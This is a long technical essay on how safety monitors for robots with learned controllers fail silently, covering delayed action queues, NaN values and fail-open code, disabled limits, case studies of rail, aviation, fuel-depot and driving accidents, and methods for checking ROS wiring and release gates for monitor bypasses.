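Large policies are slow, so many robots execute one chunk of actions while the policy computes the next. *VLASH* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch. The policy plans $K$ actions for the interval $[t, t+K)$, but with a delay of $\Delta$ steps the robot executes them over $[t+\Delta, t+\Delta+K)$, when the robot and its surroundings have changed. Software can skip the actions whose time has passed, but the policy computed the remaining ones from the same old camera image.

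*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for a common policy. The delay is about 31 milliseconds, or one control step at 50 steps a second, on a graphics card in the robot's own computer. It rises to 273 milliseconds, or 13 steps, on a slow cloud server reached over a 4G connection. In simulation, when the software made no allowance for delay, a small policy completed about 61% of tasks without delay but only 10–12% with a delay of 20 steps. These results measure task completion, not accidents, but a delay that makes an action wrong for the task may also make the monitor's approval of it out of date.

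How much this matters depends on when the monitor runs. If it checks each action as it leaves the queue, using fresh sensor data, it can still catch one that has become dangerous. If it checks chunks as they enter the queue, the scene may have changed by the time the actions run. The method that did best in Agouzoul's robot-arm tests at delays of four steps or more adds a small correction to every action at every control step. This helps with the task, but if the monitor is at the queue's entrance, the correction changes actions after they have been checked.

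Hugging Face's software has another source of old commands. To save computing time, the server that runs the policy skips a new observation if the robot's joints have barely moved since the last one. According to the blog post, this comparison misses changes in the surroundings, such as an object that has moved. If somebody reaches into the workspace of an arm that is nearly still, the arm may keep following a plan that the server computed before the hand was there. The robot can limit this problem by marking observations that the server must process.

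A queue may also keep its contents through a stop. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes a recording mode that deliberately carries the queue over from one episode to the next, because the robot doesn't reset in between. The same behaviour would be dangerous after a protective stop, because if the software pauses the queue without emptying it, the robot's first movements on restarting are ones chosen for the scene before the stop.

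UniLabSim recommends cutting the policy's feed mid-run and checking that the robot enters its safe state. With chunks of 50 actions at LeRobot's default of 30 a second, an arm could keep moving for up to 1.7 seconds after the cut. A tester can check whether queued actions survive a stop by stopping the robot when the queue is full, waiting ten seconds, moving an obstacle into the old path and releasing the stop. Every command that then reaches the motors should come from an observation made after the release.

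### Not-a-number values pass the comparison

Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, by a special value, NaN ("not a number"). A policy's wrapper can produce one if it divides a sensor reading by its normal spread and the spread is zero. Under the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, NaN is neither greater than, less than nor equal to anything, so this common speed limit does nothing to it:

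```python
if v > v_max:
    v = v_max
```

When `v` is NaN, the comparison is false, so the program skips the second line and sends NaN to the motors. Writing `if not (v <= v_max)` catches the NaN. Python's built-in `min` is no safer, because its result depends on argument order. If `v` is NaN, `min(v, 0.3)` returns NaN, while `min(0.3, v)` returns 0.3.

LeRobot's limit, as first written, leaves a NaN target unchanged but logs that it was clamped. The functions it uses for clamping return NaN when given NaN. The program then compares the target before and after clamping, and because NaN doesn't equal itself, it finds a difference and logs a warning that the movement "had to be clamped to be safe". It next converts the target to a whole number, and the result for NaN varies between processors.

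Nav2's monitor checks for NaN and infinite values. If it finds one, it logs an error and ignores the command, but it sends nothing in its place. A base driver that keeps applying the last velocity until a new one arrives would keep driving at 1.5 metres per second. UniLabSim recommends injecting a NaN to verify that the safety layer rejects it, and using a watchdog that holds the last safe target if no new action arrives. Holding the last target keeps a leg or arm still under position control, but it keeps a wheeled robot moving under velocity control. The NaN test should therefore be run while the robot is moving, and the robot should pass only if its wheels stop.

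### The monitor lets commands through when something fails

A monitor fails open if a crash, a timeout or missing data causes it to pass commands. Programmers often write this in by accident, while trying to keep one error from halting the whole robot:

```python
try:
    cmd = monitor.limit(cmd)
except Exception:
    log.warning("monitor failed")
base.send(cmd)
```

If `limit` crashes, `cmd` still holds the original command. A safer version starts with a stop command and replaces it only after the monitor returns an approved one.

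In the Humble release of Nav2's *collision_monitor_node.cpp*, the monitor requests data from each sensor but doesn't check whether it received any. A scanner that sends no data apparently contributes no obstacle points, so the zones look empty and the monitor lets the command through. The current version fixes this by stopping the robot if a sensor has no valid data.

Nav2 can stop a robot when its sensor data are too old, and a setting determines how old is too old. According to Nav2's documentation, the default is 2 seconds, and a value of zero turns the stop off. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot can cover 3 metres on old data before the stop, or 7.5 metres with the 5 seconds in Nav2's tutorial. The documentation's longer example sets 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner, which cuts the distance to 30 centimetres.

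The current code can still fail open in a few ways. If someone switches a sensor off in the configuration, the monitor treats it as having seen no obstacles. A zone can also receive its shape from another program while the robot runs, and the monitor skips that zone until the shape arrives. Unplugging the scanner while the robot is moving tests the timeout, but testing these two cases requires a real obstacle in every zone, soon after start-up.

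Protections that trigger when messages stop can fail because another source keeps sending them. ArduPilot has a failsafe for loss of contact with the ground station. That station may be an onboard computer of the kind that would run a learned policy. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a drone can return home, land or take another configured action if no heartbeat message arrives for 5 seconds. In *GCS Failsafe does not work (for me)*, a user killed the program on the onboard computer in flight, and the drone just hovered.

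In simulation, the user found that ArduPilot was still processing heartbeats from another sender about once a second, and each one reset the timer. The user blamed MAVProxy, a ground-station program, for returning the drone's own messages under a different identity. Specifying which sender's heartbeats should count solved the problem in simulation.

The real drone still did not return home. After landing, it would not take off again because of the ground-station failsafe, so it had probably detected the loss of contact without acting on it. One forum member suggested that the onboard computer might be switching the flight mode back. The simulated and real drones both hovered, but stray heartbeats had hidden the loss in simulation, while on the real drone the fault seems to have come after detection.

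In *Rover GCS Failsafe*, a user found that settings that disarmed a drone had no effect on a ground vehicle. *Flight Controller Monitoring Heartbeat of Edge/Companion Computer* recommends giving the onboard computer and the ground station different identities and configuring the failsafe to watch the onboard computer. A test has to connect a ground station before disconnecting it, because the failsafe stays inactive if none has ever connected.

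Heartbeats can also continue after the program they are meant to report on has frozen. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, documentation for a library that connects programs to drones, warns that the library keeps sending heartbeats even if the application around it has frozen. An optional watchdog stops them unless the application regularly confirms that it is working. The watchdog is useless if a separate timer sends that confirmation, because the timer keeps running while the application hangs. Killing the program won't reveal this fault, since that also stops the heartbeats. The tester has to freeze the control loop, for instance with an endless loop, and leave the rest of the program running.

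### The monitor reports but does not intervene

On the hospital robot, report-only mode was a setting that somebody forgot to change. Operators may need to turn off Nav2's Collision Monitor while the robot is docked, so its on/off switch is easy to leave in the wrong position. When the monitor is off, it skips its zones and republishes each command unchanged, so a list of running programs and channels looks normal. Even then, the current code still stops the robot if a sensor goes silent, so a tester who only unplugs the scanner would see the robot stop and wrongly conclude that the monitor was on. Placing an obstacle in the stop zone shows whether it is.

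Some checks were never meant to intervene. In *Joint Axis Saftey Check not working*, molu describes generating random movements for a Universal Robots arm and screening them with the function `is_within_safety_limits`. On the real robot, the function returned "true" for a position below the table. A second user had the same problem when the robot's software displayed a message that a position violated the active safety boundary, but the function classified it as safe. *Using is_within_safety_limits not giving correct results in some case* contains a similar complaint, and Ebbe (2020) mentions a workaround in *Why is there a difference between get_inverse_kin and is_within_safety_limits?*.

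These user reports describe wrong answers from the function, but a correct answer would not have restrained the arm either. In *Documentation on safeguards*, chenj102 asked how the function relates to a safeguard stop and was told that it only provides information and is not a safety function. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes protections that do restrict the arm, including limits on joint position and speed and planes that the tool may not cross. In the reported cases, the robot's own boundary worked. A tester can check this on a particular arm by removing the call to the function and commanding a forbidden position at low speed. The arm should either not move or stop before reaching that position.

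### The limit is off by default

LeRobot limits joint movements through the setting `max_relative_target`, but the change that introduced the setting left it empty, which means no limit. For the Aloha arms, the same setting had a default that capped each movement request at 5 degrees, as shown in a configuration file reproduced by Trossen Robotics, a robot manufacturer. An operator who moves from Aloha to another arm could reasonably assume that the cap still applies.

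Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* tells users to set the limit to 5 by hand for their first session and mentions that the limit may make the motion less smooth, which gives them a reason to remove it later. None of the eight example commands in Hugging Face's current instructions for running a trained policy sets a limit, so anyone who copies one gets whatever limit the robot's own configuration contains, if any.

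Even when the cap is on, it may allow fast motion, because it only limits how far each requested position can be from the joint's present position. At 30 requests a second, a cap of 5 degrees per request allows up to 150 degrees a second, and doubling the request rate doubles that.

An arm without the limit behaves normally until the policy commands a large jump. Reading the configuration file is a weak check, because a command-line option can override it and there may be too many values to review. Wang and colleagues counted 1,306 limits in PX4. A better check is to read the value from the running program and then, with the arm clear of people, request a movement slightly larger than the limit. If the limit is 5 degrees, a single request for 8 should move the joint no more than 5.

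## Accidents and near misses in which a protection was installed but had no effect

Investigators have found similar faults behind accidents and near misses on railways, in aircraft and at a fuel depot. Most of the systems involved had no learned controller, so these cases give only indirect evidence about robots. The exception is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which involved an automated driving system. Such systems have to classify what their sensors detect, and developers usually use trained neural networks to do this.

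### Cambrian Coast, 2017: speed restrictions that never reached the trains

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. Equipment in the cab displays the limit and automatically supervises the train's speed. In October 2017 the limits should have included seven temporary restrictions near level crossings where people could not see approaching trains early enough. A person who can see 200 metres of line has 24 seconds before a train arrives at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

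The cab equipment can enforce only the limits it receives. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the radio block centre restarted itself shortly after 23:00 on 19 October because of a conflict between trains' permissions. Its software triggered such restarts ten to twelve times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from the computer's memory, so a separate server had to send them again.

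This time the server sent nothing. Its program had several threads, which are parts that run side by side. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. The Operation thread, which carried data between these two, had stopped. The radio block centre therefore came back into operation with no temporary restrictions and let trains run at the normal line speed.

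The signallers' procedure was to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run again, and that night the two matched. But the screen also got its data through the Operation thread, which sent an update only when something changed. Because the thread had stopped, the screen kept showing the data from before the restart, with green flags for every restriction. The button for resuming service also became active, although the software should have blocked it. The comparison was a vacuous pass, meaning a check that succeeds without examining what it is meant to examine.

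Watchdogs monitored the server's links to the terminal and the radio block centre by checking for a message every half second. No alarm sounded because the threads at either end kept sending these messages, and nothing monitored the Operation thread itself. The same fault occurs when a drone program freezes but keeps sending heartbeats.

The failure left visible signs. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and come back green one by one as the restrictions load. With the thread stopped, they all come back at once. An "unknown exception" error would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The signallers were not required to watch the flags reload, and neither their training nor the manual mentioned the error message.

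The design had contained this weakness since the line was fully commissioned in March 2011. Logs show that the restrictions loaded correctly after a restart on 27 September 2017, and the thread could have stopped at any time after that. A stopped thread would have done no harm until the next restart, because the radio block centre still had its own copy of the restrictions.

Trains started running at 07:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the cab display, presumably because the display disagreed with the weekly paper notice of restrictions that drivers have to read. That notice did not depend on the server.

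The supplier, Ansaldo STS, knew that the server alone was not reliable enough. The speed restrictions had to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels, but the company had designed the server for level 2. The signallers' check was meant to make up the difference, but it could do so only if the screen received its data by a separate route, which no specification required. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements for a team in Spain, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the routes had to be separate. The validation test for the display did not cover a failure like this one.

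On a French high-speed line that used the same type of server, the company changed the radio block centre so that the restrictions survived a restart. It did not consider this necessary in Wales because the signallers were already checking the screen. The check therefore did some harm, since the company trusted it and so left out a fix that would have worked.

RAIB concluded that the thread probably stopped because of corruption in the server's database. Engineers working on a replica of the system reproduced the failure by stopping the thread, and they could make the thread stop by corrupting the identity of a restriction in the database. RAIB could not confirm this cause because staff had deleted the original database and lost the server's event log while getting the trains running again.

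At first, staff re-entered the restrictions by hand after every restart and ran a test train to confirm that it received them. Later they used a separate data logger to verify the upload, and maintenance staff checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. Stewart (2024) reports in a follow-up letter from the rail regulator, also titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, that the radio block centre has kept the restrictions when it restarts since May 2022. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer happen. But the broader case for the software's safety rests mainly on compliance with development standards, because conventional testing cannot guarantee that software works in every situation.

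### Boeing 737 MAX: an alert that depended on an optional dial

The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the AOA Disagree alert should appear on the pilots' flight display. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX.

The alert could not appear on more than 80% of the aircraft. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional dial, the AOA Indicator. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to keep the two features separate, and the versions delivered in early 2015 did so. Boeing then noticed that the alert could appear even when one side had no valid sensor data to compare. Collins's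 fix, in July 2015, made the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert. Boeing retested the software, found that the bug was gone and accepted the change.

The retest evidently did not include a cockpit without the dial, which would have exposed the new fault. In service, pilots had no reason to suspect the fault, because even a working alert stays dark when the sensors agree. Boeing's August 2018 flight manual for the airline Lion Air also pictured the alert and described it as working, a year after Boeing had learned that it did not work on aircraft like Lion Air's.

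Boeing found the fault through its own tests in August 2017, two years after accepting the change and three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. Staff drafted a notice to airlines, but the company never sent it. Boeing told the regulator only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. About 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert at the time of the crash.

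A working alert would not by itself have prevented the crash. An automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false data from one sensor, and the alert could not stop it. Boeing and the US regulator maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, and Boeing added that it required no specific action from the crew. The House Transportation Committee argues more convincingly that a working alert on the aircraft's previous flight, to Jakarta, could have pointed that crew, and then the maintenance staff, to the faulty sensor before flight 610 took off. Indonesia's investigators, in findings reprinted by World of Aviation, noted that Boeing had not correctly enabled the alert during development.

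Boeing said in a statement republished by ASDNews (2019) that it would make the alert standard and independent of the dial before the MAX returned to service. Airlines would be able to activate it on aircraft already delivered, so an inspector would still have to check each of those aircraft.

### Buncefield, 2005: a switch that needed a padlock

At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, staff could follow the level in tank 912 on a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling if the level rose too far. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) describes how both protections failed one night in December 2005. The gauge stuck, as it had repeatedly since a service that August, and the switch did not work. Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded.

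The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The supplier had not made this clear. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) shows that the information had to pass through several companies. The depot's engineering manager set the requirements, an integrator assembled the protection system, and a component supplier provided the switch and its manual. Elliott writes the missing instruction as a rule that maintenance technicians must put the padlock back after each test, so that the lever cannot fall or stay in the wrong place.

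A padlock looks like a guard against tampering, so someone who did not know its real purpose could leave it off without worrying. The switch does not operate during normal filling, so such a fault can go unnoticed until the next test or, as at Buncefield, until an overfill. According to *Buncefield 20 years on*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

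The lever let technicians test the switch, but it also let them leave the switch disabled after a successful test. The hospital robot has the same weakness if its monitor has a test mode that forces the verdict "person near". A technician who forgets to switch back to live sensor data may leave a monitor that no longer responds to people, along with an accurate record of a successful test. The record therefore needs a final entry, made after the technician restores the normal settings, showing that the robot slowed for a real obstacle.

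### Tempe, 2018: factory braking switched off on purpose

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

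Both companies knew the factory braking was disabled, so this was not a hidden fault like the others. They told the NTSB it was disabled because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies instead. That evening, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

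Uber's own system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time its classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting her path wrongly. Despite these errors, it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it did not brake in response. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. After that second, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

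Even without the one-second pause, the car would have hit the woman at 30 miles per hour or more, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds were left when the system recognised the emergency. If the car had braked at the maximum from that moment, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour. An engineer tracing this command path would have to record the pause and the build-up limit separately.

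Volvo simulated what its own braking would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulated sensors were ideal and the braking would have started at slightly over 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the system could prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

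Uber resolved the technical conflict before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, and Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. It had also removed the one-second pause and raised the build-up limit to 20. Uber reported no extra false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this is weak evidence of how the changes would work at 45.

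In the incidents behind Waymo's two recalls of November 2026, the software misjudged the road, but its connection to the car's controls apparently worked. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars. The first concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo counted eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The second concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The account gives no sign that a car's brakes or steering failed to carry out a command. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes is to ban the cars from freeways. This remedy does depend on a connection, because the ban protects road workers only if the software that plans each car's route applies it.

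### Patterns an engineer can look for in a robot

The signallers in Wales had a screen that showed a stored copy of the restrictions. A better design takes their status from the equipment that enforces them. According to the operator's reply in Stewart's letter, a restarted control system on HS1, Britain's high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel, loads the restrictions from the trackside signalling equipment that holds them. If a green "speed cap active" light on the hospital robot's dashboard reads the monitor's settings, it will stay green when a load correction doubles the speed. A light that compares the cap with the speed measured at the wheels would turn red. It should also turn grey when the measurements stop arriving, because an old reading looks the same as a new one.

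A restart can erase protections that people add while a system is running. Suppose a ward manager sets a temporary slow zone outside an operating theatre, and the robot stores it only in working memory. The zone works when somebody tests it but disappears when the robot restarts for its next software update, while the map on the manager's tablet may still show it. Restarting one computer at a time reveals more than restarting them all together, since the Welsh failure arose when the radio block centre restarted and the terminal did not.

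Optional equipment causes trouble because engineers tend to test the machine at hand, which may be the fully equipped one. If the hospital robot's monitor and an optional rear camera share software, a bug fix for the camera could disable the monitor on every robot sold without the camera. A manufacturer can guard against this by repeating the obstacle test on the most basic model after any change to shared code. A customer can ask which model the manufacturer tested.

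People can hide a failed protection by taking the safe action themselves. If any of the first three drivers on the Cambrian Coast remembered the restriction and slowed down, their journeys would have looked normal. In Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those runs show little about whether the cars could brake for a person in an emergency, because most runs probably never required it, and an attentive operator would have stepped in when one did. In a hospital, nurses learn to step aside for a robot that does not slow down. Their care prevents collisions, so the fault may go unnoticed until the robot meets a patient who cannot move away.

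## Checking the connections and the test suite before the system runs

Some monitors are disconnected because of a fault in the start-up files, which an engineer can find before the system runs near a patient who cannot move away. To find it, the engineer has to compare the connections the software will make with the ones its designer intended. It also helps to check whether the tests would fail if a connection were missing, because a test suite can pass for weeks without checking anything.

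### How a misspelt name disconnects a program

The software on a robot that runs ROS consists of separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels, called topics, such as the velocity channel `cmd_vel`. A node publishes to a topic to send messages and subscribes to a topic to receive them. Each node gives ROS the topic name as text, and ROS connects the publisher and subscriber at run time if the names match, so neither node contains the other's address. A launch file starts the nodes, sets their parameters and can rename their topics, so the same image-processing program can serve a left camera and a right one.

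ROS does not treat an unmatched topic name as an error, so a node that subscribes to a topic with no publisher just waits. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whose program received no motion-sensor data because the publisher and subscriber used different names, `imu/data` and `imu_data`.

Experienced teams make the same mistake. *ROSDiscover* (Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2022) describes a change to the self-driving software Autoware.AI. The developers shortened the names of several map topics, for instance from `line_class` to `line`, in the node that publishes them, but forgot to update the three nodes that subscribe to them, including `velocity_set`. Those nodes stopped receiving the map data, and the developers took two months to find and fix the bug.

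The effect on a monitor depends on which connection breaks. If the hospital robot's monitor subscribes to `cmd_vel_smooth` instead of `cmd_vel_smoothed`, it receives no commands and passes none on. The robot stands still, and somebody will probably fix it the same day. If the monitor instead subscribes to `scan` while the laser scanner publishes to `scan_front`, it receives no scans. A monitor that treats missing scans as an empty corridor, as the one in Nav2's Humble release apparently does, then lets every command through, and the robot drives normally.

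### Recovering the connections from the code

Searching the code for `cmd_vel` is a start, but programs often build topic names from parameters, function arguments and prefixes. Timperley and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 75% of topic names appear in the code as plain text. Their tool, ROSDiscover, works out the rest as far as it can, in three steps:

1. It models each node. Using the parser of the Clang compiler, it finds the calls that create publishers, subscribers and services, and works out the name that each call uses. If the name depends on a setting, the model keeps it as a symbol, such as "subscribes to whatever topic the parameter `pose_topic` names". If the tool can't work the name out, it records an unknown. Developers can describe difficult nodes by hand, which took about 29 lines per node.
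2. It assembles the system. It reads the launch file, and any launch files included in it, to find out which nodes will start, with which parameters and which renamed topics. It then replaces the symbols with real names and joins every publisher to every subscriber that uses the same name.
3. It checks the assembled system against rules written in first-order logic. One rule prohibits connections between different message types. The others concern loose ends, such as a publisher without subscribers when some subscriber with a similar name and message type has no publisher.

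The Autoware.AI bug fits the rule about similar names. After the change, the topic `line` had a publisher but no subscribers, while `line_class` had three subscribers but no publisher.

On five robot systems, ROSDiscover fully resolved 87% of 1,306 relevant calls, not counting 29 nodes on which the analysis crashed. The team also ran three of the systems in simulation and compared the connections they observed with those the tool had recovered. The tool had missed 4 of 44 elements, including 2 of 20 publishers. Even a few missed publishers matter to someone looking for bypasses, because a second route to the motors is often a publisher that nobody knew about.

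Timperley and colleagues then tried the tool on 19 real bugs from these systems' history, and it found eight. Another eight were detectable in principle, but the tool could not recover enough of the system to find them. For some bugs, the team first had to add a node that subscribed to the affected topic, because the rules ignore an unconnected topic unless another node appears to need it. This restriction limits false alarms, and the tool raised 15 on the three complete systems, few enough for an engineer to review in an afternoon.

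None of ROSDiscover's published rules limits how many programs can publish to a topic. On the hospital robot, the joystick program and the monitor both publish velocities to `cmd_vel` with the right name and message type, so ROSDiscover would report nothing. An engineer can write a rule to catch this, although Timperley and colleagues did not test one.

### What the tools leave out

Canelas and colleagues studied which configuration mistakes ROS developers make and which of them any tool can detect. They selected 228 questions that described a failed attempt to configure a robot, from about 67,000 on the forum ROS Answers, and classified them into 50 types of mistake. They then found 18 relevant techniques in papers published between 2018 and 2022 at the main software engineering and robotics venues. Together, these techniques left 27 of the 50 types unaddressed.

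No technique covered a missing node, a launch file that fails to include another launch file, or data that arrive too late to be useful, and any of these can leave a system without a working monitor. If somebody leaves the monitor out of the hospital robot's launch file and the smoother publishes straight to `cmd_vel`, every name still matches and every topic still has a publisher and a subscriber. Five techniques addressed topics without a publisher, but only two, including ROSDiscover, addressed conflicting publishers.

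Even the 23 types with some coverage may be less well covered than they appear. The forum questions did not come with runnable code, so Canelas and colleagues judged each technique by its paper and any answers its authors gave. The 228 questions are also a poor guide to how common each mistake is, since people rarely post about faults they have not noticed.

Newer tools fill some of the gaps. *ROSInfer* (Dürschmid, Timperley and colleagues, 2024) recovers what each node connects to and also builds a small state machine of the node's behavior from its source code. This helps because a correctly connected node may still ignore its input, for example while it waits for a start-up message that no other node sends. A companion tool, ROSFindBugs, checks whether every required input eventually arrives. This check could expose a problem with a monitor that stays idle until it receives a map.

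ROSInfer identified what triggers a node's messages in about 87% of cases across 532 components. It did less well on behaviour that depends on a node's internal state, which includes a monitor's on/off switch, finding 75% of what the team had identified by hand. The team's diagrams may help more than its automatic checks. In a study with 24 roboticists and students, everyone who had a diagram generated from the code found a planted connection bug, compared with half of those without one.

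ROSInfer and ROSDiscover work only on C++ code for ROS 1, the older version of the framework, so neither could check the hospital robot, which uses Nav2 and ROS 2. ROS 2 Inspector, an early tool announced in a forum post, is for the newer version. It reads Python, C++ and launch files, audits the connections it finds and compares them with a user-written policy file. Its developer acknowledges that it can miss names built at run time, plugins and some renamed topics. One reply to the post predicted that the tool's C++ analysis would fail on any reasonably complex project and recommended inspecting the connections while the robot's software is running.

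That advice is sound for a final check, although it would miss a program that runs only at night. *ROS 2 Inspector* describes a goal of separating connections known from the code from those inferred by rules of thumb and those still unresolved. For a safety check, an unresolved connection to the base should count as a possible bypass until somebody has looked at it.

### One publisher to the base

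For a robot like the one in the hospital, the most useful rule is short: exactly one program publishes to the topic that the base driver reads, and that program is the monitor. An engineer can start the robot's software with the motors disconnected and test the rule in two lines:

```python
pubs = node.get_publishers_info_by_topic("/cmd_vel")
assert [p.node_name for p in pubs] == ["collision_monitor"]
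```

On the hospital robot this test fails until somebody routes the joystick program through the monitor.

The test checks only the topic named in its first line. If a launch file has renamed the base driver's topic to `/robot1/cmd_vel`, the test checks a topic that no longer leads to the motors. A safer test looks up which velocity topics the base driver subscribes to and applies the rule to each of them. A similar rule should require at least one publisher for every sensor topic in the monitor's configuration. The engineer should repeat the test in every operating mode, including docking and manual control.

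### Proving that no path avoids the monitor

A stronger check covers every route at once, including those that run through several programs. The engineer draws the system as a graph, with an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can influence the commands that the second sends or carries out. The monitor cannot be bypassed in this model if, once the monitor is deleted, no path leads from the learned controller to the actuator. In symbols, with $G$ for the graph, $M$ for the monitor, $C$ for the controller and $A$ for the actuator,

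$$\text{there is no path } C \to \dots \to A \text{ in } G \setminus \{M\}.$$

A computer can check this by removing $M$, starting at $A$ and following the arrows backwards until it finds no new components. If it reaches $C$, the path it took is a bypass. On the hospital robot, the search goes from the wheels to the motor drive, the internal bus, the docking program and the policy, which can start the docking program. Removing that last arrow would make the proof succeed for the policy, but it would still fail for a nurse who starts docking by hand.

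The search takes a fraction of a second even for a robot with hundreds of components, so it can cover far more configurations than a tester could by driving the robot. If the launch file has ten options that are either on or off, there are 1,024 possible graphs, and a computer can search all of them, including those for the basic model without the optional rear camera and the fully equipped one. Canelas and colleagues also list a 2021 method by Kortik and Shastha that checks ROS systems with a theorem prover, and they credit it with addressing both missing and conflicting publishers.

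Searching the graph is easy, but the proof applies only to the graph, and the robot may have connections that the graph lacks. Timperley and colleagues give an example from AutoRally, a platform for aggressive autonomous driving. The node that controls the vehicle's chassis creates its command subscriptions in a loop, building a topic name for each entry in a list of commanders. ROSDiscover could not recover those names, so it missed the connection through which commands reach the vehicle.

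If an engineer knows that a publisher is missing from the model, they can add a connection from every node that might be that publisher. The proof may then fail on a robot that is actually safe, but the gap won't cause a false proof of safety. This does not help with gaps that leave no trace in the model. In ROSDiscover's tests, the missed connections came from plugins and libraries loaded at runtime, which the analysis never reached.

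A graph of ROS nodes doesn't show hardware routes. The docking program sends its messages over the robot's internal bus, so somebody has to add the bus by hand, along with everything that can write to it, including a service laptop that a technician can plug in. Configuring the robot's operating system so that only the base driver can open the bus makes one of the proof's assumptions much safer, but it doesn't stop the laptop from writing to the bus.

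A monitor can also be on every path and still change nothing, for instance because somebody has switched it off. Ruling this out requires a proof about the monitor's code, such as a proof that its speed-limiting code never returns a speed above 0.3 metres per second when a person is near, whatever the input. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most robot makers. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

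AI models that can write machine-checkable proofs are now reducing the effort these proofs take. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof about a speed limit is similar because it also concerns one piece of code and all its inputs. A no-bypass proof spans many programs and some wiring, so making code proofs easier helps with only part of it.

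### A release gate that ran none of its checks

Teams usually run checks like these automatically before each release, and the release goes ahead only if they pass. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a set of release checks that passed for about two weeks while part of it checked nothing. The software being tested looks for fault conditions in stored sensor readings from an industrial process. No robot was involved, but the same mistake is easy to make when testing one.

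The part of the gate meant to confirm that the detectors stay silent when nothing is wrong ran 0 of its 2 checks, and the part that tested consistency ran 6 of 8. A database had not finished starting up, so every check that needed it produced an error, and the gate recorded those checks as unavailable. It then counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and passed. A second rule combined the results into a single value and failed the release only if that value was "false". With no results to combine, the value was "no answer", so this rule passed as well.

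The run took only 48 seconds because much of the work had not happened, but a fast run looks healthy. An earlier step had detected the database problem and reported it as a warning, and the build continued.

This was a vacuous pass, like the signallers' comparison in Wales. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, also applies the term to checks that skip an intended comparison altogether. The simplest vacuous pass is a loop over an empty list. Suppose somebody rewrites the one-publisher test like this:

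```python
for p in node.get_publishers_info_by_topic("/cmd_vel"):
    assert p.node_name == "collision_monitor"
```

This version fails if the joystick program is on the list, but it passes if the list is empty. ROS 2 programs need a moment to discover one another after starting, so if the test runs too early, the list is empty and the second line never runs. The earlier version compares the whole list with the expected one, so an empty list fails. A test that loops over a folder of scenarios can also pass without checking anything if somebody renames the folder and the test finds no files.

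Jeon repaired the gate by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does. To reach it, the gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. For the hospital robot, the rule might look like this:

```python
def verdict(results, expected):
    if "violation" in results:
        return "fail"
    if results.count("ok") != expected:
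        return "unable to determine"    # also blocks the release
    return "pass"
```

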